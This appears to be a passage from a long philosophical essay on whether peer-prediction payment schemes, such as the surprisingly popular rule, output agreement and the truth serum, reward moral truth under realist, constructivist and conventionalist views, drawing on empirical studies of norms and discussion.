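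The realist's other option is to say that evolution favoured people who could recognize moral truths, as it favoured cheetahs that could run fast. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. The simpler hypothesis is that judging we should look after our children led our ancestors to do so, which helped them reproduce whether or not the judgment was true. This explains why the judgment spread, without assuming independent moral truths. Street also finds it clearer and thinks it better explains why people make these judgments rather than others.

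If Street is right that a realist must choose between these options, and the second fails, peer prediction would pay people for sharing an inheritance that has nothing to do with T. On yes/no questions, an influence unrelated to the truth would be right about half the time, unlike peers who are reliably wrong, so a realist should expect Ana's insight to earn about nothing. Her peers would still earn money when scored against one another, and even a survey of every country would not reveal the problem.

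*The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (Enoch, 2010) offers a realist reply. Enoch agrees that realists must explain why moral beliefs correlate with independent moral truths, and he offers an explanation in which neither causes the other. Suppose survival is generally good. Evolution favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors survive, so many of those beliefs, such as the belief that we should protect children from danger, will also be true. Our moral beliefs will then match the moral truth fairly well.

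Hanson's case for treating moral opinions as evidence lacked this kind of explanation. The explanation's weak point is its assumption that survival is good, because evolution would have led us to believe that even if it were false. A realist can answer that we face the same difficulty with eyesight, because we explain its reliability using facts about light and the eye that we learned partly by looking. This seems to me a fair answer to someone who demands a proof of reliability that assumes nothing, but it won't reassure anyone who already has a specific reason to suspect moral intuitions.

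Even if Enoch is right, his explanation supports some intuitions much more than others. It gives a designer reason to expect people to do better than chance on whether it is wrong to kill for fun, but much less reason to expect this on euthanasia or eating meat. People also evolved a strong motive to favour their own families. If morality is more impartial than this motive, respondents all over the world could be reliably wrong about Singer's question of whether it is wrong not to help distant strangers, even though they are right about many other questions.

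### Answers that are more popular than people predict

A designer may still hope to find the truth when most people are wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predict. The truth serum's information score uses the same idea, but here it selects an answer for the group.

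The explanation treats each person's answer as a toss of a coin whose bias depends on the truth. Suppose 60% of people would say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania if it weren't, and 90% would say so if it were. A majority says yes in both cases, so the majority vote doesn't show which is true. Respondents who know both figures but are unsure which applies will predict that the share saying yes is somewhere between them. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, only 60% say yes, which is lower than predicted. The correct answer, "no", is therefore surprisingly popular.

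The proof for yes/no questions follows the same steps. The correct answer gets a larger share of the votes than it would have got if it had been incorrect. Each respondent's forecast is a weighted average of those two shares, so no forecast is higher than the actual share, and most are lower. The actual share must therefore be higher than the average forecast.

These steps require several things of respondents:

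- They know how the votes would divide if each answer were correct.
- They start from the same prior, and their signals are independent once the correct answer is fixed.
- They interpret their signals correctly by Bayes' rule, and vote for an answer when its probability passes a set cutoff, such as 50%.

The proof also assumes that there are infinitely many respondents and that not all of them vote for the correct answer. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) traces the rule's success to a positive correlation between signals and the true state. Prelec and colleagues don't need to assume this correlation separately, because their ideal respondents know how their signals are related to the truth. Anyone whose signals were reliably wrong would vote the other way.

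The surprisingly popular rule does well on questions with known answers. Prelec and colleagues tested it on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of modern artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall and 48% fewer on state capitals. The art prices show why it can help. Everyone knows that most artworks are cheap, so people call an unfamiliar work cheap unless they have good reason not to. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognized this only 10% of the time. The rule corrects for the shared assumption by, in effect, classing a work as expensive once about 25% of the panel does.

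Moral convention might work like the assumption that art is cheap. Suppose 80% of people always give the conventional answer, and the remaining 20% have Ana's insight and are right 90% of the time. Convention is right about 75% of questions. When it is right, 98% of people give the conventional answer, and when it is wrong, 82% do. If respondents know all this and reason well, the results are

| | Forecast share for convention | Actual share | Surprisingly popular answer |
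|---|---|---|---|
| Convention is right | 94% | 98% | The conventional one |
| Convention is wrong | 93% | 82% | The dissenting one |

The rule is always right, even though the insightful people are outvoted whenever convention is wrong. For a moral realist, this is the theory's most attractive result.

It depends on what respondents know about the dissenters. If they underestimate the number of dissenters and forecast that 99% of people will give the conventional answer, dissent is surprisingly popular on every question, and the rule will be wrong whenever convention is right, which is 75% of the time. Or suppose the 20% are cranks who are wrong 90% of the time, but everyone, including the cranks, believes they have Ana's insight. The forecasts will be the same as in the table, but the cranks will dissent mostly when convention is right, and the rule will give the wrong answer to every question.

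People can learn from experience how those who know a state capital answer differently from those who don't. Someone who knows that Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg has probably met people who thought it was Philadelphia, and can check an atlas to see who was right. Nobody has a comparable record of when moral dissenters were right. To forecast in the way the proof requires, Ana would need to know what share of people would call eating meat wrong if it were wrong, and what share would do so if it weren't. She can treat it as possible that eating meat is wrong and possible that it isn't, as Cowen and Hanson suggest for unproved mathematical claims, but it is hard to see how she could estimate either share.

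A respondent will probably base her forecast of other people's answers on polls, her friends and what people say in public. The surprisingly popular answer is then whichever one is more common than people predicted, for whatever reason. Suppose 30% of people privately think that an ethnic minority deserves fewer rights, but respondents predict that only 10% do, because people who hold this view rarely admit it. The rule would select that view as correct.

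Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on respondents' information and competence, and that misleading evidence can make it choose a wrong answer. They suggest asking which answer is more likely "given current evidence". That wording makes the claim more modest, but if people's moral intuitions are misleading, the designer still gets the wrong answer.

The rule is also more complicated for questions with more than two possible answers. Several answers can be more popular than predicted, so the designer needs a formula that uses the forecasts of each group of voters. Researchers are still developing the theory for rankings, such as a list of acts from least to most wrong. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) examines when the rule can identify a true ranking.

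### Anchoring the score with settled questions

The answers alone can't show whether a crowd is reliably right or reliably wrong, so the designer needs some information about T from elsewhere. She can get it by adding moral questions she regards as settled to the survey, such as whether slavery was wrong or whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun. She then checks the answers against her key, much as the teaching assistant in Gao and colleagues' proposal grades a sample of essays.

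This would fix the problem of signs if people's reliability were the same on every question. Someone who is right only 30% of the time has less than a 2% chance of getting more than half of 20 settled questions right. The designer could stop people who fail from serving as reference peers, or reject a crowd if everyone in it fails. Ana would no longer lose money for being right among people who are usually wrong.

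The designer has to assume that her own answer key is correct. Street's argument applies to the key too, because it consists of moral judgments that the designer holds fixed in order to test others. A realist who takes that argument seriously can't answer it by pointing out that slavery is obviously wrong. But almost everyone who wants to reward good moral answers accepts that slavery was wrong, and a designer who doubted it would have no reason to trust any scoring method. I don't think having to assume that the key is correct should stop her.

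A more troublesome assumption is that people who do well on settled questions will also do well on unsettled ones. Schamberger's examples give a reason to doubt it. Western democracies have all abolished slavery, and he agrees that there are good reasons to think they were right, but they disagree about euthanasia. If realism is true and circumstances don't explain the disagreement, some of them are wrong about euthanasia even though they all pass the test on slavery.

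The two-cause model shows why this could happen. Questions seem settled to the designer largely because respectable people now agree about them, so on these questions convention is right. People who report convention will get 95% of them right, and people who report their consciences only 70%. If the designer chooses the highest scorers as reference peers, she will mostly choose people who report convention. On the contested questions, where convention is less reliable, comparing Ana's answers with theirs will reward her for conforming.

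In a society that practised slavery, the method could have done harm. A designer might have thought it settled that slavery was permissible and included that answer in her key. An abolitionist would then have failed the test, and the designer would have excluded her from the reference peers for poor moral judgment.

Questions on which convention is wrong would separate the two groups much better, because people who report their consciences would be right on them 70% of the time and people who report convention only 5%. But the designer can't get such questions from a list of things that everyone accepts. She would have to include in her key answers that most respectable people around her reject, and defend them with her own moral arguments.

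## What is rewarded if moral truth is what reasoners would agree on after reflection

Constructivists tie moral truth to what people would accept after suitable reasoning. This avoids the evolutionary problem that Street raises for realists but creates a different one for peer prediction. The shared state becomes a verdict that people would reach under conditions that real respondents rarely meet. Ana should therefore be compared with hypothetical peers who meet those conditions, but any scheme has to score her against actual people. Constructivists also disagree about whether everyone would reach the same verdict.

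### One verdict for everyone or one for each person

John Rawls, whose 1980 lectures brought the word "constructivism" into moral theory, thought a procedure could determine what is just. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes his "original position", in which free and equal citizens agree on terms of cooperation without knowing who they are or what they care about most. A designer could apply this by asking Ana which law on assisted dying she would choose if she didn't know whether she would be religious, secular, healthy or dying.

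For T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would be prohibited by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. This test gives great weight to a single good objection. Suppose a rule suits almost everybody but places a terrible burden on one person in a hundred. That person's objection may be enough to reject the rule, but most respondents will approve of the rule if they have never thought about people in that position. If Ana has thought about them, she will disagree with nearly every peer. The designer could reduce this problem by collecting objections and showing them to everyone before they answer.

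Kantian constructivists hope to derive moral principles from the nature of rational agency. Christine Korsgaard argues that when people choose their ends, they treat their own capacity for rational choice as valuable, and that consistency requires them to value it in others too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) gives her example of a Mafioso, who cannot justify his conduct by principles that apply to everybody. Her critics reply that something can be necessary for valuing anything without being valuable itself. If Korsgaard is right, Ana and Ben would reach the same moral principles by reflecting separately, whatever they valued at the start.

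Each of these theories gives respondents one shared state, like the quality of the restaurant. Street's own constructivism, which she calls Humean after David Hume, does not. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes a definition on which something is a reason for a person if her judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" her other judgments about reasons. Two people's reasons are therefore alike only as far as their starting values and circumstances are alike. Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who valued other people's suffering above everything, would have reason to torture people for fun.

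On this view, Ana and Ben each have their own right answer to a question about what they have reason to do. Let

o = 2 · P(Ana's right answer = Ben's right answer) − 1

so that o is 1 if their values always lead to the same answer and 0 if they do so half the time. If yes and no are equally likely and each person's errors are independent, Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme pays them

o · s_Ana · s_Ben / 2

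where each strength measures how well a person's answer matches her own right answer. Suppose everybody has a strength of 0.6. Ana earns 0.18 from a peer whose values always lead to the same answers as hers, 0.09 from one whose values do so 75% of the time, and less than nothing from Caligula if they usually lead to opposite answers.

Now suppose 80% of respondents share one set of values, the other 20%, including Ana, share another, and the two sets lead to the same answer half the time. On average, a member of the majority earns 0.144 and Ana earns 0.036. Ana is equally good at working out what follows from her values, but she earns less because fewer respondents share them.

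The designer could instead score Ana only against people who share her values, perhaps finding them with a statistical model that looks for more than one cultural answer key. If the model found two keys, a realist would have to decide which was right. On Street's view, both could be right, each for the people whose values it reflects. The designer would still need to check that each group shared values and not just customs that its members would give up on reflection.

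Asking Ana and Ben about somebody else can restore a single shared state. For Street, a person's reasons depend on that person's own standpoint. If the designer describes a doctor's values in detail and asks whether that doctor has reason to lie to her patient, Ana and Ben are both trying to work out what follows from the doctor's values. But the designer would then learn what the doctor has reason to do, which may not be what the designer wanted to know about lying.

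### What reflection earns

Suppose there is a single verdict that everyone would reach. Without reflecting, a person matches it 60% of the time, which is a strength of 0.2. After some hours of reading and thinking, she matches it 80% of the time, a strength of 0.6. If errors are independent, the average payments per question are

| Ana's peers | Ana doesn't reflect | Ana reflects | Gain from reflecting |
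|---|---|---|---|
| Haven't reflected | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Have reflected | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Reflection triples Ana's pay in both cases, but the gain is three times as large among peers who have reflected. If she needs more than 0.08 in extra pay to make the effort, she will reflect among reflective peers but not among unreflective ones. It is therefore stable for everybody to reflect or for nobody to. If nobody reflects, each person earns 0.02 and would lose by being the first to make the effort. If everybody reflects, each is left with 0.10 after subtracting 0.08 for the effort, and nobody gains by stopping. Reflection becomes worthwhile for Ana once more than half her peers do it. The designer can also make it worthwhile among unreflective peers by more than doubling every payment.

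She could do better by scoring Ana against a majority vote. A majority of 101 people who haven't reflected would match the verdict about 98% of the time, because their independent errors would mostly cancel out. Against that majority, Ana would earn about 0.10 if she didn't reflect and 0.29 if she did. A large crowd of unreflective people could therefore replace the hypothetical reasoners.

That works only if their errors are independent. Suppose the unreflective people repeat convention, as in the two-cause model. Each knows the conventional answer 95% of the time, and convention matches the reflective verdict 61% of the time. Each person's answer still matches the verdict 60% of the time, but now they earn 0.405 per question from one another. If Ana reflects, she earns 0.06 from them, so reflecting lowers her earnings by 0.345 per question, before counting the effort. A majority vote doesn't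 help her, because the majority gives the conventional answer more reliably than each person does.

To avoid needing reflective peers, the designer might ask people to predict the verdict they would reach after long reflection. An online survey of about 1,000 people in the US suggests that most would predict their present view. It asked about eight moral issues, including abortion, eating meat and closing borders. More than 80% of respondents thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years. Most of those who didn't consider early abortion immoral said they wouldn't change their minds if given strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious.

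The respondents were more flexible about how a society should settle such disagreements. The survey presented seven ways of arriving at a good policy, including democracy, thinking about the issue for a very long time, and a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree. It also described a future society in which everyone was better educated than today's professors, considered every perspective and wanted to find the best solution. On average, people approved of all seven methods in that society. When asked to suppose that the result would be the opposite of their own view on abortion, they still leaned towards approving every method except following friends and family.

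These answers suggest that people might accept being scored against peers who had reflected. But they are weak evidence, because the sample wasn't nationally representative and survey respondents tend to agree with statements put to them. The questions were also about what makes a good policy, and a person can accept a policy as fairly chosen while thinking it morally wrong. Most respondents expected the methods to produce results slightly closer to their own views than current opinion is, but people on opposite sides of the abortion debate can't all be right about that.

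### Choosing peers who judge in good conditions

The designer can look for actual people whose judgments come closer to the hypothetical verdict. Rawls suggested how to recognize them in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). For Rawls, a competent moral judge has at least normal intelligence and knows the relevant facts. She looks for reasons on both sides, reconsiders her opinions when she hears new reasons, and tries to allow for her own prejudices. She can also imagine what each of the conflicting interests means to the people who have it.

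Rawls then describes the conditions under which such a person's judgment counts as "considered":

- she has nothing to gain or fear from deciding either way;
- the case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that isn't especially difficult;
- she has looked carefully into the facts and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak;
- she feels certain;
- competent judges have decided similar cases in the same way at other times and places;
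- she hasn't reached her judgment by deliberately applying ethical principles.

The first condition conflicts with paying people for their answers. If Ana doubts that honesty pays, she has a financial reason to choose the popular answer. The designer can solve the problem for the reference peers by paying them a flat fee and scoring only the other respondents. Ana's incentive to be honest depends on her peers reporting honestly, not on how the designer pays them. But a flat fee doesn't reward the peers for thinking hard, so the designer has to choose people who will do it anyway.

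Most questions in experimental philosophy would fail the second condition, because Rawls wanted cases that people had faced and had a chance to think about. Nobody taking Schoenegger's survey, for example, had ever had to decide whether to torture a terrorist. A designer who applied the condition would be left with questions about promises, debts and sick relatives, and few about trolley problems.

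Requiring judges to agree is risky for a different reason. Three judges who toss coins will agree on about a quarter of all yes/no questions. If the designer keeps only those questions, the judges will seem to agree perfectly. She should therefore use one group of judges to choose the questions and another to score respondents. She will also lose many of the questions she most wants answered, such as those about euthanasia, because competent judges disagree about them.

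Even a considered judgment is only a starting point for reflection. In Rawls's later method of reflective equilibrium, a person compares her considered judgments with general principles and revises either until they fit together. For example, Ana might be certain that eating meat is fine, then find that she can't defend it with any principle she accepts about causing pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the full version of the method would require her to consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument for it, which is impossibly demanding. The same entry notes that someone can have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly and still be confident in a gross mistake.

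A panel of people who have studied a question closely should come nearer to the verdict than people who have only judged it in good conditions. The panel can be small. For example, twenty people could each spend a week studying assisted dying, and the designer could score thousands of respondents against their answers. Variety in the panelists' training matters more than their number, since people who studied under the same teacher may share mistakes.

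Such a panel may also never converge. Two people can each bring their own principles and judgments into perfect agreement and still disagree with each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that philosophers have underestimated how hard it is to combine agreement within each person with agreement between people. If careful people with different starting points reach different verdicts however long they think, a designer who began with Rawls's picture of a single answer will in practice have several, as on Street's view.

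### Scoring answers after a discussion

Discussion is a quicker way to make people consider each other's reasons. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan et al., 2019) tested its effects on audiences at two public events, analysing data from 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. The Buenos Aires audience heard four stories. In one, two siblings have safe, consensual sex once and keep it secret. In another, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby to save the rest of the family. In the third, a couple end a pregnancy at 20 weeks. In the fourth, researchers delete an artificial intelligence that has asked them not to. The Vancouver audience heard the story about the artificial intelligence and one about a company that lets parents select their children's traits.

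Each person first rated how acceptable the action in each story was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. They then formed groups of three and discussed each story for up to two minutes. Each group wrote down a rating if they could agree on one, or an X if they couldn't. Navajas and colleagues told them there was no advantage in agreeing. In Buenos Aires, everyone then rated the stories again privately.

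People began far apart. Depending on the story, between 34% and 56% first chose either 0 or 10. Groups were more likely to agree when their first ratings were closer together, and when the person whose rating was in the middle was confident. That person's first rating also had the most influence on the group's rating. Navajas and colleagues conclude that confident moderates act as mediators. Their influence might come from seeing what is right on each side, or just from offering a number that both sides will accept.

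The private ratings show how much people influenced one another. Navajas and colleagues predicted the final rating of a person at one extreme of a group from her own first rating and that of the person at the other extreme. In groups that reached agreement, her own rating had a relative weight of 0.67 and the other person's had 0.33. In groups that failed to agree, the other person's weight was 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also had 98 students rate the stories twice with an unrelated quiz in between. Among people at the extremes, 12.8% of these students changed their minds, compared with 45.5% of those who had held a discussion.

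This influence breaks conditional independence within each group. Suppose three people each match the verdict 80% of the time, and after a discussion they all adopt the first speaker's answer. They still match the verdict 80% of the time, but when they are scored against one another, each person's average reward would rise from 0.18 to 0.5 per question, the most the scheme can give when yes and no are equally common.

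The designer can fix this by scoring Ana only against members of other groups. She would still earn 0.18 if her group merely copied its first speaker, but 0.32 if discussion raised everyone's accuracy to 90%. For the same reason, the designer should count each group as a single respondent when pooling the answers.

The results from Buenos Aires suggest that two minutes of discussion produced agreement within groups but not across the audience. The standard deviation of the whole audience's ratings rose on three of the four stories (from 3.9 to 4.2 for abortion, for example) and fell only for the smothered baby, from 3.7 to 3.5. Ratings should have drawn closer together if every group had been moving towards the same verdict. The average rating of each story moved by less than a point. Groups' averages became more extreme in 41.1% of discussions and more moderate in 42.5%.

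People nevertheless became more confident, by 0.52 points on the 10-point scale if their group had agreed and by 0.21 if it hadn't. A designer who followed Rawls and kept only judgments people felt sure of would therefore keep more answers after a discussion, whether or not the answers had improved.

Two minutes is very little time, and longer discussions with good information might bring the views of separate groups closer together. That would be better evidence than agreement within a group, but if every group read the same briefing, its slant could move them all in the same direction. The designer could give the groups briefings by different authors and check whether their views still converge.

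### Certifying that reflection went well

To select reflective peers, someone has to decide who has reflected properly, and the designer may think people have reflected well when they agree with her. Rawls recognized this problem in 1951 and refused to define competent judges by their verdicts or by the principles they accept. He wanted to support principles by showing that competent judges' decisions fit them, which would be circular if he had chosen the judges for accepting those principles.

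The designer doesn't need a moral answer key to check some of the traits he lists. She can test whether a person knows the facts about assisted dying and can state each side's case in a way its supporters accept. She can ask the same question again a month later, though a stable answer may only show that the person is stubborn.

Judging reasonableness is harder. Scanlon's test requires people to tell a reasonable objection from an unreasonable one, and he doesn't think a procedure can settle which is which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that truths about what counts as a reason are not constructed. A designer who accepts his theory therefore has to ask whether her reference peers can recognize reasons. A realist faces much the same difficulty in asking whether they can recognize moral facts.

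Street's version needs the least outside judgment. To certify Ana's reflection, the designer could check whether she resolves conflicts among her values, without deciding whether they are good. But Caligula would pass the same test if his cruel values were coherent.

Choosing judges by their traits has an advantage over choosing them by their answers to settled questions. The abolitionist whose answers differed from those a slave society considered settled could have passed Rawls's test, which requires a judge to give each interest in a conflict the care she would give it if it were her own. A slave owner who couldn't imagine a slave's interests as his own would have failed it.

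But the test also depends on whose interests are considered. Rawls wrote only about human interests, so a person could meet all his requirements without ever considering what slaughter is like for a cow. If the designer uses his list to choose reference peers for the question of whether eating meat is wrong, she may get a panel that overlooks the main objection. If she requires the panel to give the cow's interests the same care as their own, she has already decided much of the question she wanted them to answer.

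## What is rewarded if moral truth is what a community accepts

If conventionalism is true, a designer who pays people for repeating convention is paying them for being right. In the two-cause model, the right answer to each question is then C, the conventional one. A respondent who reports her conscience among people who report convention still earns much less than they do, but now she should, because her answers are a weaker guide to C. Each person's pay is exactly proportional to how well her answers track the community's norms.

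If moral truth is what a community accepts, then skill at forecasting the community's norms counts as moral knowledge. On questions about right and wrong, the competence that cultural consensus theory estimates would be moral competence.

Conventionalists still have to say what it takes for a community to accept something. Schamberger points out that conventionalism requires a fairly broad consensus. If a community divides 55 to 45 over euthanasia, it may have no norm on the issue, and then a scheme has no right answer to reward. Under majoritarianism, a related view, the standpoint of the 55% would determine the right answer. Conventionalists must also choose between what members privately think and what they all recognize as the community's view, because the two can differ and different schemes reward different ones.

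### Paying people to match the most common rating

Economists already use a form of output agreement to measure norms. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) define a social norm as a population's shared perception of how appropriate an action is, which members expect one another to know. They pay respondents for giving the most common rating. This gives people a reason to hide an unusual opinion, which is a defect when a designer wants honest opinions but helps Krupka and Weber because they want to measure the shared perception.

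They recruited 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan, who read about someone dividing money with an anonymous stranger. Economists call this a dictator game, because the stranger has no say. Respondents rated every possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and the instructions defined "appropriate" as consistent with moral or proper social behaviour. At the end, the experimenter picked one action at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it was the most common in the session. The scale had no neutral point, because respondents trying to match each other might all have chosen it whatever the norm was.

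Some respondents read a standard version, in which the decider starts with $10 and may give some away. Others read a "bully" version, in which both people start with $5 and the decider may give or take. The average ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed between the two versions, even though the possible final divisions are the same.

| Decider's and stranger's final money | Standard version | Bully version |
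|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Respondents treated taking $1 from a stranger as worse than giving him only $4, although he ends up with $4 either way. They agreed much less about great generosity. For giving away all $10, 43% chose "very appropriate" and 26% chose "very inappropriate".

Krupka and Weber then had 106 other people make the decision with real money. They assumed that people care about money and about norms, so that the value of an action is

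β · (money kept) + γ · (appropriateness rating)

Keeping a little more than half, instead of splitting equally, reduces appropriateness more in the bully version than in the standard one, so we would expect more people to split the money equally in the bully version. Leaving aside the few who gave away more than half, 37% split it equally in the bully version and 17% in the standard one. Krupka and Weber estimate, from the weights that best fit the choices, that people would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

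The ratings also helped explain some puzzling earlier results. In one experiment, deciders could leave with the $10, and the other person would never learn there had been money to share. A majority left, and average sharing fell by about half. Respondents in the matching task rated leaving at −0.07, far better than staying and keeping everything. The estimated price of complying with norms was $5.68, almost the same as before, but it was $2.67 in another experiment with smaller stakes.

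People in a matching task could coordinate on something other than a norm, as Krupka and Weber acknowledge. Respondents might, for example, rate actions by how common they expect them to be. But most rated the equal split very appropriate, though few deciders in the standard game chose it. Ratings from sessions held years apart in Pittsburgh and Michigan were also nearly identical. In a later paper also called *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) collected ratings separately from deciders, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found that a respondent's role made no difference.

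These tests support using the method to measure norms about sharing small sums of money. Whether it also measures moral truth is a philosophical question, and only conventionalists are likely to think it does.

### What a matching game can find out

Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, analyse what output agreement can elicit in general. They prove that if a question has one correct answer for any given state of knowledge, it can be stable for both players to give the answer that follows from their common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Anything else Ana knows is useful to her in a matching game only if it helps her predict Ben's answer.

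This suits a norm in Krupka and Weber's sense, because people recognize such a norm jointly. But a community can accept something without its members knowing that they all know it. An example from Waggoner and Chen, restated here in moral terms, shows what can then go wrong. Suppose 40% of communities are strict, 35% relaxed and 25% permissive. Strict communities condemn a doctor who lies to a dying patient, and the other two kinds accept the lie. Ana can tell only whether a community is strict, and Ben can tell only whether it is permissive. The designer asks them what their community thinks of the lie and pays them if their answers match.

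Suppose they live in a permissive community. Ana knows that it isn't strict, so she knows that it accepts the lie. Ben also knows that it accepts the lie. But Ana thinks it 58% likely that the community is relaxed. If it were, Ben would know only that it wasn't permissive, think it 53% likely to be strict, and say "condemned" if he answered honestly. So Ana says "condemned" to match him. She also says it in strict communities, so Ben does best to say it everywhere. They both end up always answering "condemned", even in a permissive community, where both are certain that people accept the lie.

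It would be just as stable for Ana and Ben to both answer "accepted" for every community. That would also fit their common knowledge better, since 60% of communities accept the lie. People who start from their honest answers and then adjust to each other won't necessarily reach the answer that fits common knowledge, but Waggoner and Chen show that they will if the question asks for an average and the payment falls with the square of the distance between their answers. A conventionalist could therefore ask what percentage of the community condemns the lie. The answers would settle on the percentage that common knowledge implies, which still leaves out whatever only Ana or only Ben can tell.

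The designer therefore gets little from a respondent who knows a community unusually well. A priest who has heard confessions for thirty years may know that his parishioners privately accept contraception. If the other respondents don't know this, he can't use it to match their answers. Waggoner and Chen identify such expert knowledge as the obstacle for every scheme that uses neither an answer key nor assumptions about what respondents know.

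### Private support that people underestimate

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold an opinion and wrongly believe that most others reject it. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, looked for something like it among young married men in Saudi Arabia. They gathered 500 men in Riyadh in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. On their phones, the men answered anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in their session had said yes. The closest guess won a $20 gift card.

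Eighty-seven percent of the men agreed, but on average they guessed that only 63% did. Nearly three-quarters guessed too low. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed and 92% guessed too low.

The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues gave half the national sample a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal an opinion about women's work. By comparing these totals with those for a list that lacked the statement about women, they estimated support at 80%, close to the figure from asking directly.

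In the Riyadh sessions, output agreement and the truth serum would usually have favoured the same answer. Men who supported women's work guessed on average that 64% of the others did too, so a typical supporter trying to match them would have honestly said "agree". Opponents guessed on average that 46% of the others supported it, so a typical opponent would have honestly said "disagree". Only men who guessed that they were in the minority would have had a reason to lie.

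The truth serum would also have favoured "agree", because that answer was more common than the men expected. The table gives approximate information scores for two of the surveys and for a hypothetical case.

| | Actual support | Average guess | Better answer for matching, on that guess | Score for "agree" | Score for "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh sessions | 87% | 63% | Agree | 0.32 | −1.05 |
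| National survey, 2020 | 84% | 56% | Agree | 0.41 | −1.01 |
| Riyadh neighbours (hypothetical) | 87% (assumed) | 44% | Disagree | 0.68 | −1.46 |

The scores are approximate because the truth serum uses the geometric mean of the forecasts, and Bursztyn and colleagues report the ordinary average. The geometric mean is lower, so the exact scores would be higher for both answers. If even one man forecast that nobody would give a particular answer, the geometric mean for that answer would be zero and its score would be infinite, so a designer would also have to limit extreme forecasts.

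In the last row the two schemes do favour opposite answers. Three to five months after the sessions, the researchers telephoned the men and asked how many of 30 randomly chosen neighbours would agree. Men who had never seen the results guessed 44% on average. A man who made that guess and wanted to match his neighbours would have said "disagree". But the guesses were unpaid, and nobody surveyed the neighbours. The 87% comes from the sessions, whose participants were all young married men with some college education, so support among the neighbours could have been lower.

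The misperception also depends on the topic. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimate of support for women working in general, but found markedly different patterns in beliefs about how women's work affects the family. A designer therefore can't assume that people underestimate liberal opinions on every question.

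### Personal beliefs and expectations about others

A conventionalist has to say which of these figures shows what Saudi society accepts. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes three attitudes that people often confuse. A personal normative belief is what someone thinks people ought to do, an empirical expectation is what she expects others to do, and a normative expectation is what she thinks others believe she ought to do. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Bicchieri argues that a social norm exists when enough people prefer to follow a rule on condition that they have both kinds of expectation. A norm can therefore survive after most people have stopped believing that people ought to follow it.

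The Saudi men's personal beliefs favoured women's work. Their normative expectations were less favourable, and they had little reason to expect other men's wives to work outside the home, since only 4% of the men in the national survey had a wife who did. Bursztyn and colleagues also show that normative expectations influenced what men did. They told half the men in Riyadh how many others in their session had agreed. Of these men, 32% then signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. In the later telephone calls, 16% of the informed men and 6% of the others said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home.

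If "accepts" refers to personal beliefs, then by 2017 it was true among these men that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Most of the men underestimated how many others shared that view. A conventionalist who defines acceptance this way doesn't need peer prediction, because she can get the answer from an anonymous survey. She can then pay people for accurate forecasts of the survey result, as the researchers did with their gift card. The truth serum's prediction score also rewards accurate forecasts. With actual support at 87%, a man who forecast 63% would lose 0.145, and one who forecast 85% would lose 0.002.

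If "accepts" refers to what people jointly recognize, an anonymous survey of opinions is the wrong standard for scoring answers, and Krupka and Weber's method is closer to what the conventionalist needs. But moral truths can then depend on people's mistakes about each other's opinions. For example, telling the men the survey results could make it permissible for women to work, even if no man changed his mind about whether they should.

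Publishing the results would also change what the schemes reward. If everybody knew that support was 87%, output agreement would reward the answer "agree" 87% of the time. Under the truth serum, both answers would score about zero, because neither would be more common than people expected.

Misperceptions are probably worst on subjects that people avoid. In their 2020 survey, Bursztyn and colleagues asked 703 men how often they discussed women's work with male friends and relatives. Men who discussed it very often underestimated support by 4 points on average, while men who discussed it very rarely underestimated support by 40. The men who rarely discussed it may have kept quiet because they expected disapproval, so this doesn't show that conversation corrects the mistake. But it gives a designer a reason to be especially careful with questions about taboos.

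### Whether payment makes people answer by the norm

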